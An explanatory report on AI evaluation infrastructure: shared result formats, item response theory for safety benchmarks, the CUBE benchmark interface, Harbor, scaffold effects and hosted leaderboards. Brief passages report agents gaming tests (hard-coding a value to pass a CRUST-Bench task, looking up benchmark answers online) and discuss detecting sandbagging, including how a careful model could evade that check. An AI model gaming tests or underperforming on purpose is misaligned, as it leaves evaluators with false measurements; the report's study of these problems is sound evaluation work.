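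Nobody may edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it, because an edit could change the basis of studies that have already used it. To correct a record, a contributor adds a new one, and the two records link to each other. A retracted record stays in the collection with a flag and a short reason, so anyone who downloads the whole collection has to filter out the flagged records. Batzner and colleagues describe these rules as a proposal, because no contributor had yet disputed a record at the time of writing.

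The same caution applies to conflicting scores. The two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B are both valid records, and the harness field shows why they differ. If somebody submitted a third score without naming the harness, the validator would accept it with a warning. Batzner and colleagues also imagine a harder case, in which an agent's developers object that a leaderboard tested it with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new run. This policy is sensible for an archive, which can't rerun the test, but a buyer or regulator who needs one number would still have to choose between the two scores.

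### Who changes the schema?

Small changes to the format, such as a new optional field, need only a maintainer's approval. For a change that would break existing records or programs, a contributor makes a public proposal, the community discusses it, and the maintainers try to reach consensus. If they can't, the majority decides and the dissent is recorded in the change log.

In practice the discussion can be slow. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* lists 79 open comments on the schema in July 2026 and no resolved ones. Some concern file names, but others affect what the data mean. One user pointed out that an average over a whole suite, such as HELM's "mean win rate", looks exactly like the score on a single benchmark, so the user's software has no reliable way to distinguish them. Another asked how to record systems that pass work between several models, and was told this would have to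 wait for a more modular version.

The contributors also disagree about the field that records the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer. Some results come from LLM Stats, a site that collects scores from other sources. If the field describes LLM Stats, a score that a company reported for its own model could be labeled third-party. A proposed fix, still open in July, would base the field on whoever produced the score. One reviewer asked why the schema records only the evaluator's link to the developer, when a link to the benchmark's makers might matter too.

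### From records to Evaluation Cards

Most readers will never open these files. Evaluation Cards, another project of the coalition, combines them with descriptions of the benchmarks and models on a website that has separate views for researchers and policy readers.

The software first has to work out which names refer to the same thing, since sources may write "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". It then gives every score a path with up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH:

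| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the claim is about one part of one version of MATH. It would also clarify the Grok 2 record by listing the hardest level of GAIA as the split, but only if somebody supplied that detail.

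The website calculates four signals from the records. Reproducibility shows whether the settings needed to repeat a test are missing. Completeness measures how much of the recommended documentation exists. Provenance shows the benchmark's known risks and whether the developer or somebody else reported the score. Comparability flags noticeable differences in scores for the same model and benchmark, whether between setups or between organisations.

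The signals on the live site differ greatly from those in the paper. In November 2026, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* covered 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 78% lacked at least one item of the setup, compared with 96.5% in the paper's audit. Disagreement between organisations was 21%, compared with 51.9% in the paper. These differences are not enough to conclude that evaluators have become much more open or consistent, because the collection has more than doubled and the site may count setup items and comparable groups differently from the paper.

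### What item-level results make possible

An average score doesn't show which questions a model got right. Two models that both score 60% may have solved quite different problems, and a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help distinguish the models. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, uses the individual answers to jointly estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty.

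In its simplest version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and at three units it is 95%. A computer searches for the values of θ and b that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

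The formula also gives the information that an answer provides about ability, P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. A question that the model has a 95% chance of getting right provides less than a fifth as much. An adaptive test therefore estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks a next question whose difficulty is close to that estimate, as some computerised school exams do.

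In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a large test of this approach, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues. It fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%. Fixed sets of questions chosen with the theory also predicted full scores better than random sets of the same size.

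Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. So the eight safety scores contain less independent information than they seem to. A single benchmark can also measure more than one thing. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, found that the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark mostly measure safety, while its harmless prompts, which test for needless refusals, are more closely linked to general reasoning. Averaging the two results makes it harder to see how a model does on either.

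Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could also detect simple sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, and could detect when a company had changed the model behind an online service. A model that deliberately gets random questions wrong will miss some easy questions and still answer some hard ones correctly, which is unlikely at any level of ability. A more careful model could fail only the hard questions, which would make it look like a weaker model that isn't sandbagging.

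The savings also depend on earlier full runs. If all 192 models answered every question, it took close to a million answers to choose the ten questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, a separate study, reports a more modest saving of at least 80%, and only on benchmarks where the short test can closely reproduce the full ranking. The need for full runs is probably the best practical argument for a shared store of item-level results, since one group's full runs can let everyone else use shorter tests. But much of Every Eval Ever can't be used this way, because results copied from papers are usually just averages.

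*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also raises some doubt about the method itself, because AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were made. A school exam may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, whereas Batzner and colleagues had 55 models and 350 questions when they analysed JudgeBench, a benchmark for models that grade other models. Many language models are also closely related, so 55 of them provide less evidence than 55 unrelated students would. The short tests look useful for routine monitoring, but an occasional full run would still be needed to check that they work on new kinds of models.

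### Who uses the format?

The shared collection on the Evaluation Cards site also includes AISI's study of how computing budgets affect test scores, with results on seven benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on how much computation agents may use changes both their measured abilities and the apparent speed of AI progress. The settings block matters because an agent's score is hard to interpret without knowing that cap, even if the evaluator carefully recorded everything else.

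The clearest case of outside adoption is Drupal, a free system for building websites. Four of its AI projects were developing their own ways to store test results, so Drupal proposed using Every Eval Ever as the common layer and putting its own extra data in the format's section for additional details. One of Drupal's modules can now export and import records in this format. Drupal's *Sharing results* explains that the module refuses to import a different measurement under an identifier it already has. The module also leaves out the questions and answers, because Drupal intends the file as evidence about a run, not a copy of it. Drupal's users can exchange comparable averages this way, but other researchers can't use the files for item response analysis.

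A format can spread without a central institution. Drupal sites, for example, can pass records to each other without sending them to the coalition. A converter can also copy scores from the repository to Hugging Face's model pages. The developers of the leading models are harder to persuade to use the format. Only 8% of results on the Evaluation Cards site are first-party, and Batzner and colleagues expect that AI companies may keep leaving out the settings for their closed models. The schema has a place for those settings, but the coalition cannot make anyone fill it in.

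## How does a common interface for benchmarks work?

A common interface lets every platform start a test, pass on the agent's actions and get a score back in the same way, whereas a result format covers only what evaluators write down afterwards. The fullest proposal for such an interface is CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments), which a group led by ServiceNow AI Research published in March 2026.

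### Four benchmarks, four kinds of setup

A benchmark of exam questions is mostly a file, which a harness can read line by line. An agent benchmark also needs surroundings in which the agent can act, and benchmark authors have built these in very different ways. Lacoste and colleagues compare four popular benchmarks:

| | WebArena | SWE-bench | OSWorld | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | Copies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit | A software project with a bug | A full desktop system | The live internet and some local files |
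| Hosting | One virtual machine that all tasks share | A separate container for each task | A virtual machine, reset from a snapshot for each task | Files to download |
| Tools | Basic browser controls, which most users replace | Terminal commands | Mouse and keyboard | None |
| Main bottleneck | Slow resets | Constant building and downloading of containers | More than 20 GB of memory per agent | Search quotas and token costs |

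SWE-bench is fairly easy to connect, since most agents can already use a terminal and most platforms can start a container. But code written for SWE-bench is little help with WebArena, where the tasks share one set of websites. An agent that posts in WebArena's copy of a forum changes what the next agent finds there, so somebody has to reset the sites or run the tasks one after another. University clusters also tend to block the sites' default network ports, so somebody has to reconfigure the sites for each installation.

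GAIA has almost nothing to install, yet Lacoste and colleagues rate the effort of connecting it as high. Its users have to supply their own search engine, document reader and other tools. If two groups choose different tools, their scores for the same model may differ for that reason alone.

### 1,500 adapters or 305

Suppose there are 300 benchmarks and 5 platforms, and people want to run every benchmark on every platform. Without a common interface, they need an adapter for each combination, or 300 × 5 = 1,500 adapters. With a common interface, each benchmark's author writes one wrapper and each platform's developers write one connector, so they need only 300 + 5 = 305 pieces of code.

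The figure of 300 benchmarks is realistic. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that hosts CUBE, counted 307 agent benchmarks in April 2026 and cited forecasts of 500 to 700 by the end of the year. The 1,500 adapters are an upper limit, because nobody needs every combination of benchmark and platform. The saving also depends on the number of platforms. With two platforms, the standard reduces the number of adapters from 600 to 302. With one, it saves nothing, since 300 adapters would be enough without it.

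The same arithmetic applies to agents. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harbor, the harness behind Terminal-Bench 2.0, supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks by May 2026. Connecting 80 benchmarks to 22 agents one pair at a time would take 1,760 pieces of code, but Harbor needs only 102, one for each benchmark and one for each agent.

### One task, call by call

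CUBE has four layers: the task, the benchmark, the package and the registry. The task layer combines two existing interfaces. Gym, which researchers have long used to train software with rewards, has calls to reset an environment, take a step and receive a reward. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a newer standard that lets language models find and use tools.

Consider a task from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 bug reports people have checked by hand. Gontier, Lacoste and Cabezas, in *SWE-bench Verified*, their entry in the CUBE registry, describe what the agent gets: the problem statement and a copy of the code from before the fix. A run could go like this:

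| Call | Who makes it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| cube/spawn | Harness | The benchmark starts the task and returns an address for it |
| cube/reset | Harness | The task returns to its starting state and sends the problem statement |
| tools/list | Agent | The agent gets a list of available actions, such as running a command |
| tools/call | Agent | The agent runs a command and reads the output, as often as it needs to |
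| cube/evaluate | Harness | The project's tests run on the changed code, and the harness gets a reward |
| cube/close | Harness | The task shuts down and frees its resources |

The agent passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the other tests still do.

With Gym alone, the agent takes a step and waits for the result, so it can do nothing else during a three-second web search. MCP calls let it start the search and meanwhile plan its next move or use another tool, as some newer benchmarks require.

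An optional call gives the harness privileged information, such as the correct answer or the source code of the scoring rule. Researchers often use a language model as a judge to work out why an agent failed, but these judges frequently misidentify the cause. The extra information should help the judge, provided the harness doesn't reveal it to the agent.

### Benchmark, package and registry

The benchmark layer manages what the tasks share, such as WebArena's websites, which take a lot of resources to start and which many tasks can reuse. It has calls to describe the benchmark, list its tasks, start a task, check on running tasks and shut everything down. *WebArena Verified* (Gontier, Younis and colleagues) describes a checked version that has 812 tasks on six web platforms and can run up to four tasks at once. The CUBE version of OSWorld runs only one task at a time, according to *OSWorld*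 (Sareen, Jaiswal and Lacoste).

The package layer covers installation. A user installs the benchmark like any other Python package, then specifies which network ports are free and which tools to use. CUBE requires every benchmark to come with default tools, so a WebArena user can start with a working browser tool and can replace it through a setting.

The registry is a searchable catalogue. Each benchmark's entry lists the number of tasks, the hardware, the licences and any legal complications, such as cloned websites. The registry links to packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, instead of storing benchmark code, so authors keep control of their work.

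### How does anyone know that the wrapper works?

Every CUBE package must include a few debug tasks and a debug agent, which is a script that solves them with a fixed sequence of actions. If the script does not get a reward of 1.0, either the script or the scoring code is wrong. The check costs almost nothing to run because it doesn't use a language model, and developers can repeat it after every change.

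But a debug agent that submits a correct solution tests only whether a right answer passes, not whether a wrong answer fails. Agents can exploit tests that accept wrong answers. In CRUST-Bench, a coding benchmark, Harbor's reviewers found a task that an agent could pass by writing a fixed value into the code, because the tests never checked whether the computation had run. A debug agent with an honest solution would have scored 1.0 on that task, so its score would not have revealed the fault.

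Lacoste and colleagues also plan stress tests that run many tasks in parallel. The tests check that a reset always restores the same state, that the tasks do not affect each other, and that the benchmark stays within its declared limits on memory and other resources. A benchmark that passes earns a compliance badge in the registry.

Benchmarks can enter the registry before anyone has stress-tested them. According to AI Alliance's *CUBE Registry*, a submission can go in without human review if the submitter has the right to change the entry, the package installs and has the required calls, and a language model finds no problem with the entry. The stress test runs afterwards on rented machines, because most agent benchmarks are too large for the free machine that handles submissions. A benchmark that fails stays in the registry with the status "degraded".

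In June 2026, the entries for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were marked "degraded" and the one for WebArena Verified was marked "active", but all three pages stated that the stress test had not yet run. Users should therefore not take "active" to mean that a benchmark has passed the test. The OSWorld entry also describes 369 scenarios but counts 368 tasks. One missing task makes little difference to a score, but a debug agent would not detect it if many more were missing.

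### Inspect's three parts

The Inspect harness uses a simpler division, in which each task has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains samples, each usually with an input and a target, such as a question and its correct answer. The solver produces the model's response. It can be a single request to the model or an agent that uses tools for an hour. The scorer compares the response with the target, for example by exact matching or by asking another model to grade it.

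This division makes it easier to see what changed between two runs. In the dispute over LLaMA 65B's MMLU score, the questions were the same. The word "Choices" in the prompt would belong to the solver, and the rule for deciding which letter the model had picked would belong to the scorer, so a researcher could change one and keep the other.

Inspect's three parts are for people who write and run their tests in Inspect, while CUBE is meant to make a benchmark usable from any platform. For a set of exam questions, Inspect's parts are probably enough, and CUBE's extra layers would be a burden. The layers are more useful for a benchmark like WebArena, where the shared websites are part of neither the dataset nor the solver.

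### Five other systems

Lacoste and colleagues compare CUBE with several other platforms. They are promoting one of the competitors, but their comparison shows that the systems standardise different things:

| System | Developer | What it standardises | Size in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | ServiceNow and partners | How to package and call a benchmark | 9 benchmarks |
| Harbor | Terminal-Bench team | The files that make up a task | 46+ adapters |
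| OpenEnv | Meta and Hugging Face | Calls to an environment for training agents | 30+ environments |
| NeMo Gym | NVIDIA | The separation of scaffold, environment and model | 40+ environments |
| AgentBeats | Berkeley-led team | Messages between a judge agent and the agent under test | 250+ benchmarks |
| Exgentic | IBM Research | Translation between existing agents and benchmarks | not stated |

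Harbor puts every benchmark into the four-part format of a Terminal-Bench task, then runs complete agents such as Claude Code on the tasks. This suits SWE-bench well. But each Harbor task has its own container, and Harbor does not manage services that several tasks share, so its catalogue in March included neither WebArena nor OSWorld.

OpenEnv and NeMo Gym come from model training, where an agent attempts the same kinds of tasks thousands of times and learns from the rewards. OpenEnv uses the familiar reset and step calls and shares environments through Hugging Face, but users have to set up any shared servers themselves. NeMo Gym runs the scaffold, environment and model as separate services, so engineers can add machines to whichever is slowest.

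AgentBeats turns the benchmark into an agent that acts as a judge. The judge sends a task to the agent under test, which replies through a standard messaging protocol. Exgentic leaves agents and benchmarks unchanged and translates between them from outside.

The projects are less separate than they appear in the table. Several of Exgentic's developers co-wrote the CUBE paper, and an AgentBeats judge could use a CUBE benchmark through a small connector.

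### Parity experiments

Harbor also checks whether an adapted benchmark gives similar scores to the original, which CUBE's debug agent does not do. Whoever adapts the benchmark first has to show that all the reference solutions pass. They then run a parity experiment, testing the same agent and model with the same settings several times on both the original benchmark and the Harbor version. If the adapter is faithful, the average scores should differ by no more than chance would explain.

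Suppose three runs of the original benchmark score 40, 42 and 44%, and three runs of the Harbor version score 41, 43 and 45%. The averages are 42 and 43%, each with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the one-point gap isn't evidence that the two versions differ. But the experiment would probably also miss a true difference of two points. More runs would reduce the error but cost more. Harbor pays for the model calls, which probably makes contributors more willing to run the experiments.

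Shi and colleagues also had each adapter reviewed by a bot, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer. These reviews produced more than 10,000 comments, but some faults still got through. One was in the adapter for GAIA2, which simulates events that the agent has to respond to. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached a later human audit, the adapter never triggered the events that the scoring code needed. Every attempt therefore timed out, which would have made the tasks look extremely hard without the audit.

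Parity is also limited because an adapter that faithfully copies a benchmark copies its errors too. In the same audit, reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. That rate can't be generalized to whole benchmarks, because broken tasks are concentrated among those that no agent can solve, but it suggests that a platform needs to check the tasks as well as the adapters.

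### Does the field need a standard?

Lacoste and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal, including that the market should choose the interface. Researchers would move to the best platform, and its interface would become the standard. Lacoste and colleagues reply that no single platform is likely to win, because platforms are already specialising in evaluation, training or particular subjects. Meanwhile, platforms would compete on how many benchmarks they have connected, when they should compete on quality.

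Events since March support this only partly. Harbor grew from 46 adapters to more than 80 by May, so competition over catalogues does at least connect benchmarks. Adapters are also becoming easier to write. AI Alliance's *Authoring a CUBE* recommends that authors begin with Claude Code, which interviews them about the benchmark, writes most of the package and tests it. The same kind of agent could write adapters for five platforms, so producing 1,500 adapters is less daunting than when people had to write each one. But someone still has to check them, and Harbor's 10,000 comments suggest that checking is now the larger part of the work.

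Another objection is that converters between the existing platforms would be enough. One reply is that somebody would still have to write a translation layer for each pairing. This is weak, because five platforms need at most 5 × 4 = 20 one-way converters, far fewer than 1,500, and Exgentic needs only one adaptor for each agent and benchmark. A stronger reply is that converters add new ways for things to break, because they can't carry over what the target format lacks. For example, a WebArena task does not fit into a format that has no place for a shared server.

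Some rival systems have begun to connect in this way. *Harbor*, a guide to NVIDIA's NeMo Fabric software, explains how the Harbor system can handle the tasks and scoring while NeMo Fabric selects and runs the scaffold. So far, NVIDIA has qualified the combination end to end for only two agents.

Lacoste and colleagues favor connecting hundreds of benchmarks over agreeing on a few good ones and connecting those properly. They argue that developers would tune their agents to a small set, which would gradually lose touch with real use.

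The best evidence on whether a few benchmarks can represent many comes from Harbor, where Shi and colleagues ran 8 models on 54 benchmarks, with two scaffolds for each model. They selected 12 of the benchmarks and found that each of the other 42 ranked the systems much like at least one of the 12, with a rank correlation of 0.7 or more (1 would mean an identical order). Three tasks per benchmark were enough to approximate its ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92. These results seem to favour a small canonical set of benchmarks.

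But the models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any test can separate them. Ranking the five best models with 12 benchmarks would be harder. Scores on specialised benchmarks, such as FinanceAgent, were also difficult to predict from the rest. And choosing the 12 required running all 54 first, which the common interface made practical. Shi and colleagues later used these results to pick the 82 tasks of Harbor-Index, a small and difficult test drawn from 29 benchmarks.

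The last objection is that CUBE's design may be more complicated than many benchmarks need. Lacoste and colleagues largely concede this but argue that having some standard matters more than having theirs.

### Too many standards?

That concession raises an objection they do not list. If any standard will do, Harbor's or OpenEnv's might do just as well. Several groups now offer a way to wrap a benchmark once and use it widely. If there are three standards and each platform supports only one, authors who want to reach every platform have to wrap each benchmark three times. In the earlier example, that raises the total from 305 pieces of code to 3 × 300 + 5 = 905. Good converters between the standards would reduce it to about 311.

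This duplication has already started. The Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark was written for Harbor, and Lacoste's *Terminal-Bench 2* presents a second version of its 89 tasks for CUBE.

CUBE was still small in mid-2026. In April, the AI Alliance reported ten wrapped benchmarks and said connections to the major platforms were "in active development". In June, PyPI listed six benchmark packages under the lead author's account, one of them a set of simple arithmetic problems, and four more on the AI Alliance's page. AI Alliance's *CUBE Standard* described the software as an alpha version whose interfaces might change. Users can submit results to the registry to help others check their setups, but by June it had received two for Terminal-Bench 2 and none for SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld or WebArena Verified.

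The CUBE project aimed to reach a critical mass of benchmarks by the end of 2026. In June it had about an eighth as many benchmarks as Harbor, and it is unclear how many benchmarks and platforms adopted it in the second half of the year. CUBE may have the best chance of adoption among benchmarks that need shared servers or full desktops, which fit poorly into Harbor's format.

### Same benchmark, different scaffold

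Even if every platform adopted the same interface, agents' scores would not automatically be comparable. The interface fixes how an agent reaches the benchmark, but the scaffold still decides what the model sees, which tools it has and when it stops. Batzner and colleagues show the effect with results from CocoaBench, a benchmark for general digital agents:

| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Average time per task | Total cost |
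|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | 378 s | $111 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 45.1% | 502 s | $166 |
| GPT-5.4 | Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | 597 s | $342 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 34.0% | 694 s | $301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 25.5% | 674 s | $195 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cocoa Agent | 30.7% | 715 s | $186 |

Sonnet 4.6 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro when Sonnet runs in OpenClaw, but loses when it runs in Claude Code, its own developer's scaffold. The percentages are consistent with a test of 153 tasks, and with so few tasks, a gap of 8.5 points between two scaffolds could be due to chance. The difference in cost is clearer, as GPT-5.4 cost three times as much in Cocoa Agent as in Codex and solved fewer tasks.

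CORE-Bench Hard, where the ranking of the two Claude Opus models reversed when the scaffold changed, has only 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 35 of them in Claude Code and 19 in CORE-Agent, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. Opus 4.1 solved 19 in Claude Code and 23 in CORE-Agent, a difference that chance could easily explain. So Claude Code clearly helped the newer model, but it may not have harmed the older one. Claude Code was also cheaper for both models. Running Opus 4.5 cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent.

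Across the 54 benchmarks in the Harbor study, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, Shi and colleagues found that the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scaffolds differed by 0.087. The gap between models is large partly because the models were so unequal in ability. Leading models often differ by only a few hundredths, so a scaffold effect of 0.087 could easily change which one ranks higher.

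On Harbor-Index, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, the plain scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 leads when both models use Terminus-2 and when each uses its developer's scaffold. But a table that listed GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 beside Opus 4.8 in Claude Code would put Opus ahead by one task out of 82.

Some of these differences arise because Terminus-2 works only with text, so a model that could read a chart or a chess position from an image never gets the image. Harbor looked at tasks that a model solved in one scaffold but not in the other. When the task depended on an image, models solved it in the other scaffolds 12 times and in Terminus-2 once. For all other tasks, the counts were 37 for the other scaffolds and 39 for Terminus-2.

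Shi and colleagues address this problem by running each model in two scaffolds. The shared scaffold shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the developer's own is closer to what customers use. Using both scaffolds doubles the number of runs, and CUBE does not require it. CUBE also lets users replace the default tools, so an agent can have different browsers in two runs that both comply with the standard. Readers can compare the scores properly only if the records name both the scaffold and the tools.

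## Where do the tests run, and who pays for the machines?

Testing an agent requires some machines to run the model, with specialised chips if the model is large, and others to run the environment the agent works in, such as a desktop or a folder of code. These machines often belong to different organisations. A university might run SWE-bench's containers on its own cluster while the model runs in a company's data centre.

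### Three arrangements

An evaluator can test a model through the developer's online service, or get a copy of the model and run it. Alternatively, each party can run the test itself under common rules.

| Arrangement | Who sees the test items | Who sees the weights | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator calls the developer's service | The evaluator, and the developer's servers | The developer | The model behind the name, its filters and its speed |
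| The developer hands over the model or a container | The evaluator | The developer and the evaluator | The serving software and numerical precision |
| Each party runs the test | Everyone who takes part | Each model's own developer | Local software and settings, and which run a party reports |

The first arrangement is the usual one for closed models. Its weakness is that an evaluator who tests a model twice under the same name might be testing two slightly different systems. Kapoor and Stroebl found that some providers swap the weights behind an unchanged address without telling anyone. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to various hosts, could also serve different quantizations of a model under one name. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, which saves memory but can change the answers.

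The developer's servers also receive every test question. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether it does, which matters a lot for secret test sets.

If the developer hands over the model, the evaluator can keep the test questions to itself. This is easy for open models, which anyone can download. For closed models, the developer has to trust an outsider with the weights, its most valuable files, and a container doesn't by itself hide them from whoever owns the machine. The evaluator also has to run the model correctly, and this can go badly wrong, as HELM's empty answers from Pythia show. A developer could fairly object that a poorly run copy is not the product its customers use.

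In the third arrangement, nobody has to hand over weights, but everybody needs the questions and a precise description of the run. According to Chlebus in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, every NVIDIA model release since Nemotron 3 Nano has come with such a description, giving the exact prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules. In the same slides, Chlebus asks whether an evaluator scores cut-off answers as zero or drops them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and runs out of space on 10 others. Its score is 60% under the first rule and 67% under the second.

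Even a detailed description of a test may not be enough to reproduce its results. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used a shared tool to measure the speed of brain simulations on supercomputers. In several cases they got significantly different results from supposedly identical specifications, and some of the discrepancies took months to explain. The tool had a central store of basic configurations, but researchers typically overrode them on their own machines.

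These tests measured speed, which depends on hardware far more directly than the accuracy of an answer does, so AI scores probably vary less between machines. Agent tests with time limits are more like these speed tests. As a remedy, Vogelsang and colleagues want one common entry point that launches every benchmark, with experts maintaining the instructions for each supercomputer. Researchers would no longer have to set up the software individually, but the machines could stay where they are.

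### Hosted evaluation before agents

Researchers were using shared evaluation sites long before language models became agents. CodaLab, which Microsoft and Stanford University helped to start in the 2010s, let competition organisers upload data and a scoring program. Participants submitted predictions or code, and the site returned a score. CodaLab's successor, Codabench, extended this to other kinds of benchmark, including ones where participants submit datasets. EvalAI, from researchers at Georgia Tech, accepted containers and let organisers connect their own machines for scoring.

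Dynabench, which Facebook launched in 2020, asked people to write questions that would fool a current model. It later ran submitted models on its own servers, which let it compare their speed and memory use as well as their accuracy. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists Dynabench among the projects that made the case for governance rules in evaluation, while others had mainly offered larger datasets.

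These sites mostly handled tasks in which a program reads an input and returns an output. An agent may work for hours, so an evaluator has to run hundreds of sandboxes (sealed-off environments) at once to finish a benchmark in reasonable time. Prime Intellect, which sells computing for AI training and evaluation, calls this a huge bottleneck that researchers often overlook. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but academic groups describe the same problem.

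### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, is probably the best public example of one team running many agent benchmarks on shared infrastructure. The team's software rents virtual machines from Microsoft Azure, installs each task, starts the agent and shuts everything down afterwards. Setting up one benchmark could previously take a person a week, and HAL cut this to hours. To test a scaffold, a user only has to supply a function that takes a task and returns an answer.

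HAL also filled gaps in earlier testing. Before HAL, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for at least four of its listed models using the same scaffold. The new runs produced some surprises, including that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy more often than not.

The team had to repair a lot of other people's software. LiteLLM, a program that translates requests for different model providers, did not at first support GPT-5's reasoning mode. Several scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed an option from its o3 and o4-mini models. In a fragmented field, every group that uses these tools may have to find and fix such faults separately.

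Because HAL kept the full logs, its team could find problems that weren't visible in the scores. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face and looked up the answer. One scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, contained leaked test data. The team discovered the leak only after paying for expensive runs, and then excluded those results.

By April 2026 HAL had grown from 21,730 attempts to 26,597, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The team had also paused tests of new models to work on reliability. This was reasonable, since a single run of an agent can mislead, but leaderboard users then had to look elsewhere for results on newer models. A field that relied on one such facility would need some guarantee that it kept running.

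### A benchmark with no machine of one's own

In November 2026 Hugging Face showed that evaluators no longer need to build a system like HAL's. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes tests of six open models on Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a difficult private benchmark from Google. Hugging Face's infrastructure handled everything, including the sandboxes and the records of what each agent did.

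Such a test would usually take a workstation, several paid accounts and a laptop that stays awake for a day. A single task can contain several applications, and grading may need a second container and another language model as judge. Rogge used harnesses not designed for this benchmark, and parts of the process broke. The code is public, so other groups can reuse the fixes.

A smaller example from Hugging Face shows how a breakdown can appear in the results. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) argues that shared tools let test makers spend their effort on the subject and on checking the scores. The guide rebuilds a laboratory task in which an agent analyses the light scattered by graphene, a form of carbon. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), reports that the model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. It produced no results file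 in 11 of these cases and got the analysis wrong in only two. Both kinds of failure received the same score, so anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model was bad at physics.

Hugging Face supplies the machines, while Google remains the benchmark's author. Hugging Face is therefore a partial hub, providing a shared execution environment without the authority to decide which benchmarks matter or whose score is official.

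### What identical machines fix

Running tests on identical machines removes differences caused by hardware. In *Is it agentic enough?*, Hugging Face tested how easily agents can use different versions of a software library. It ran every combination of model, version and task on the same hardware, so a new version couldn't seem faster just because it ran on a better computer. A fixed container likewise gives every agent the same files, programs and library versions.

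But the container doesn't include the model when the evaluator calls it over the internet, so of two agents in identical sandboxes, one may wait twice as long for each reply. Suppose a task takes 90,000 tokens of output and has a limit of 45 minutes. A model on a server that produces 50 tokens a second finishes in 30 minutes and passes. The same model on a server that produces 25 tokens a second would need an hour, so it fails.

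Time limits can have a large effect on scores. The Korean summary cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which OpenAI models lost up to 29.9 points when the auditors replaced the Codex scaffold with Terminus-2. The gap shrank when the auditors allowed more time per task, so they attributed it mainly to the time limit and less to the models' abilities. A hub would have to decide whether to measure speed. A customer may well care about speed, but a government that wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous should probably allow more time.

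HAL used standard virtual machines, but errors in the environment still occurred in about 40% of its runs on AssistantBench, which sends agents to find information on the web, and on CORE-Bench. When a benchmark depends on outside services, a website may load for one agent and block the next.

Some randomness also remains between runs. The EvalEval Coalition's post cites a TAU-bench agent that scored 60% on a single run but only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed all eight times on only about 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). The much higher figure of 25% implies that it solves some tasks nearly every time and others only now and then, and a single run can't show which are which.

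Running each test eight times would reduce the random error in the average score to about a third, since that error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. It would also cost eight times as much. By the post's estimate, HAL's original study would then have cost about $320,000, compared with the $40,000 its team spent.

### Sharing robots

A central facility is easier to justify when the equipment is physical. RoboChallenge, which the robotics company Dexmal and Hugging Face launched in 2025, keeps real robot arms at a shared site. Developers run their models on their own computers, receive the cameras' images over the internet and send back movement commands. The weights stay private, but the developers see the test, as they do when an evaluator sends queries to their service.

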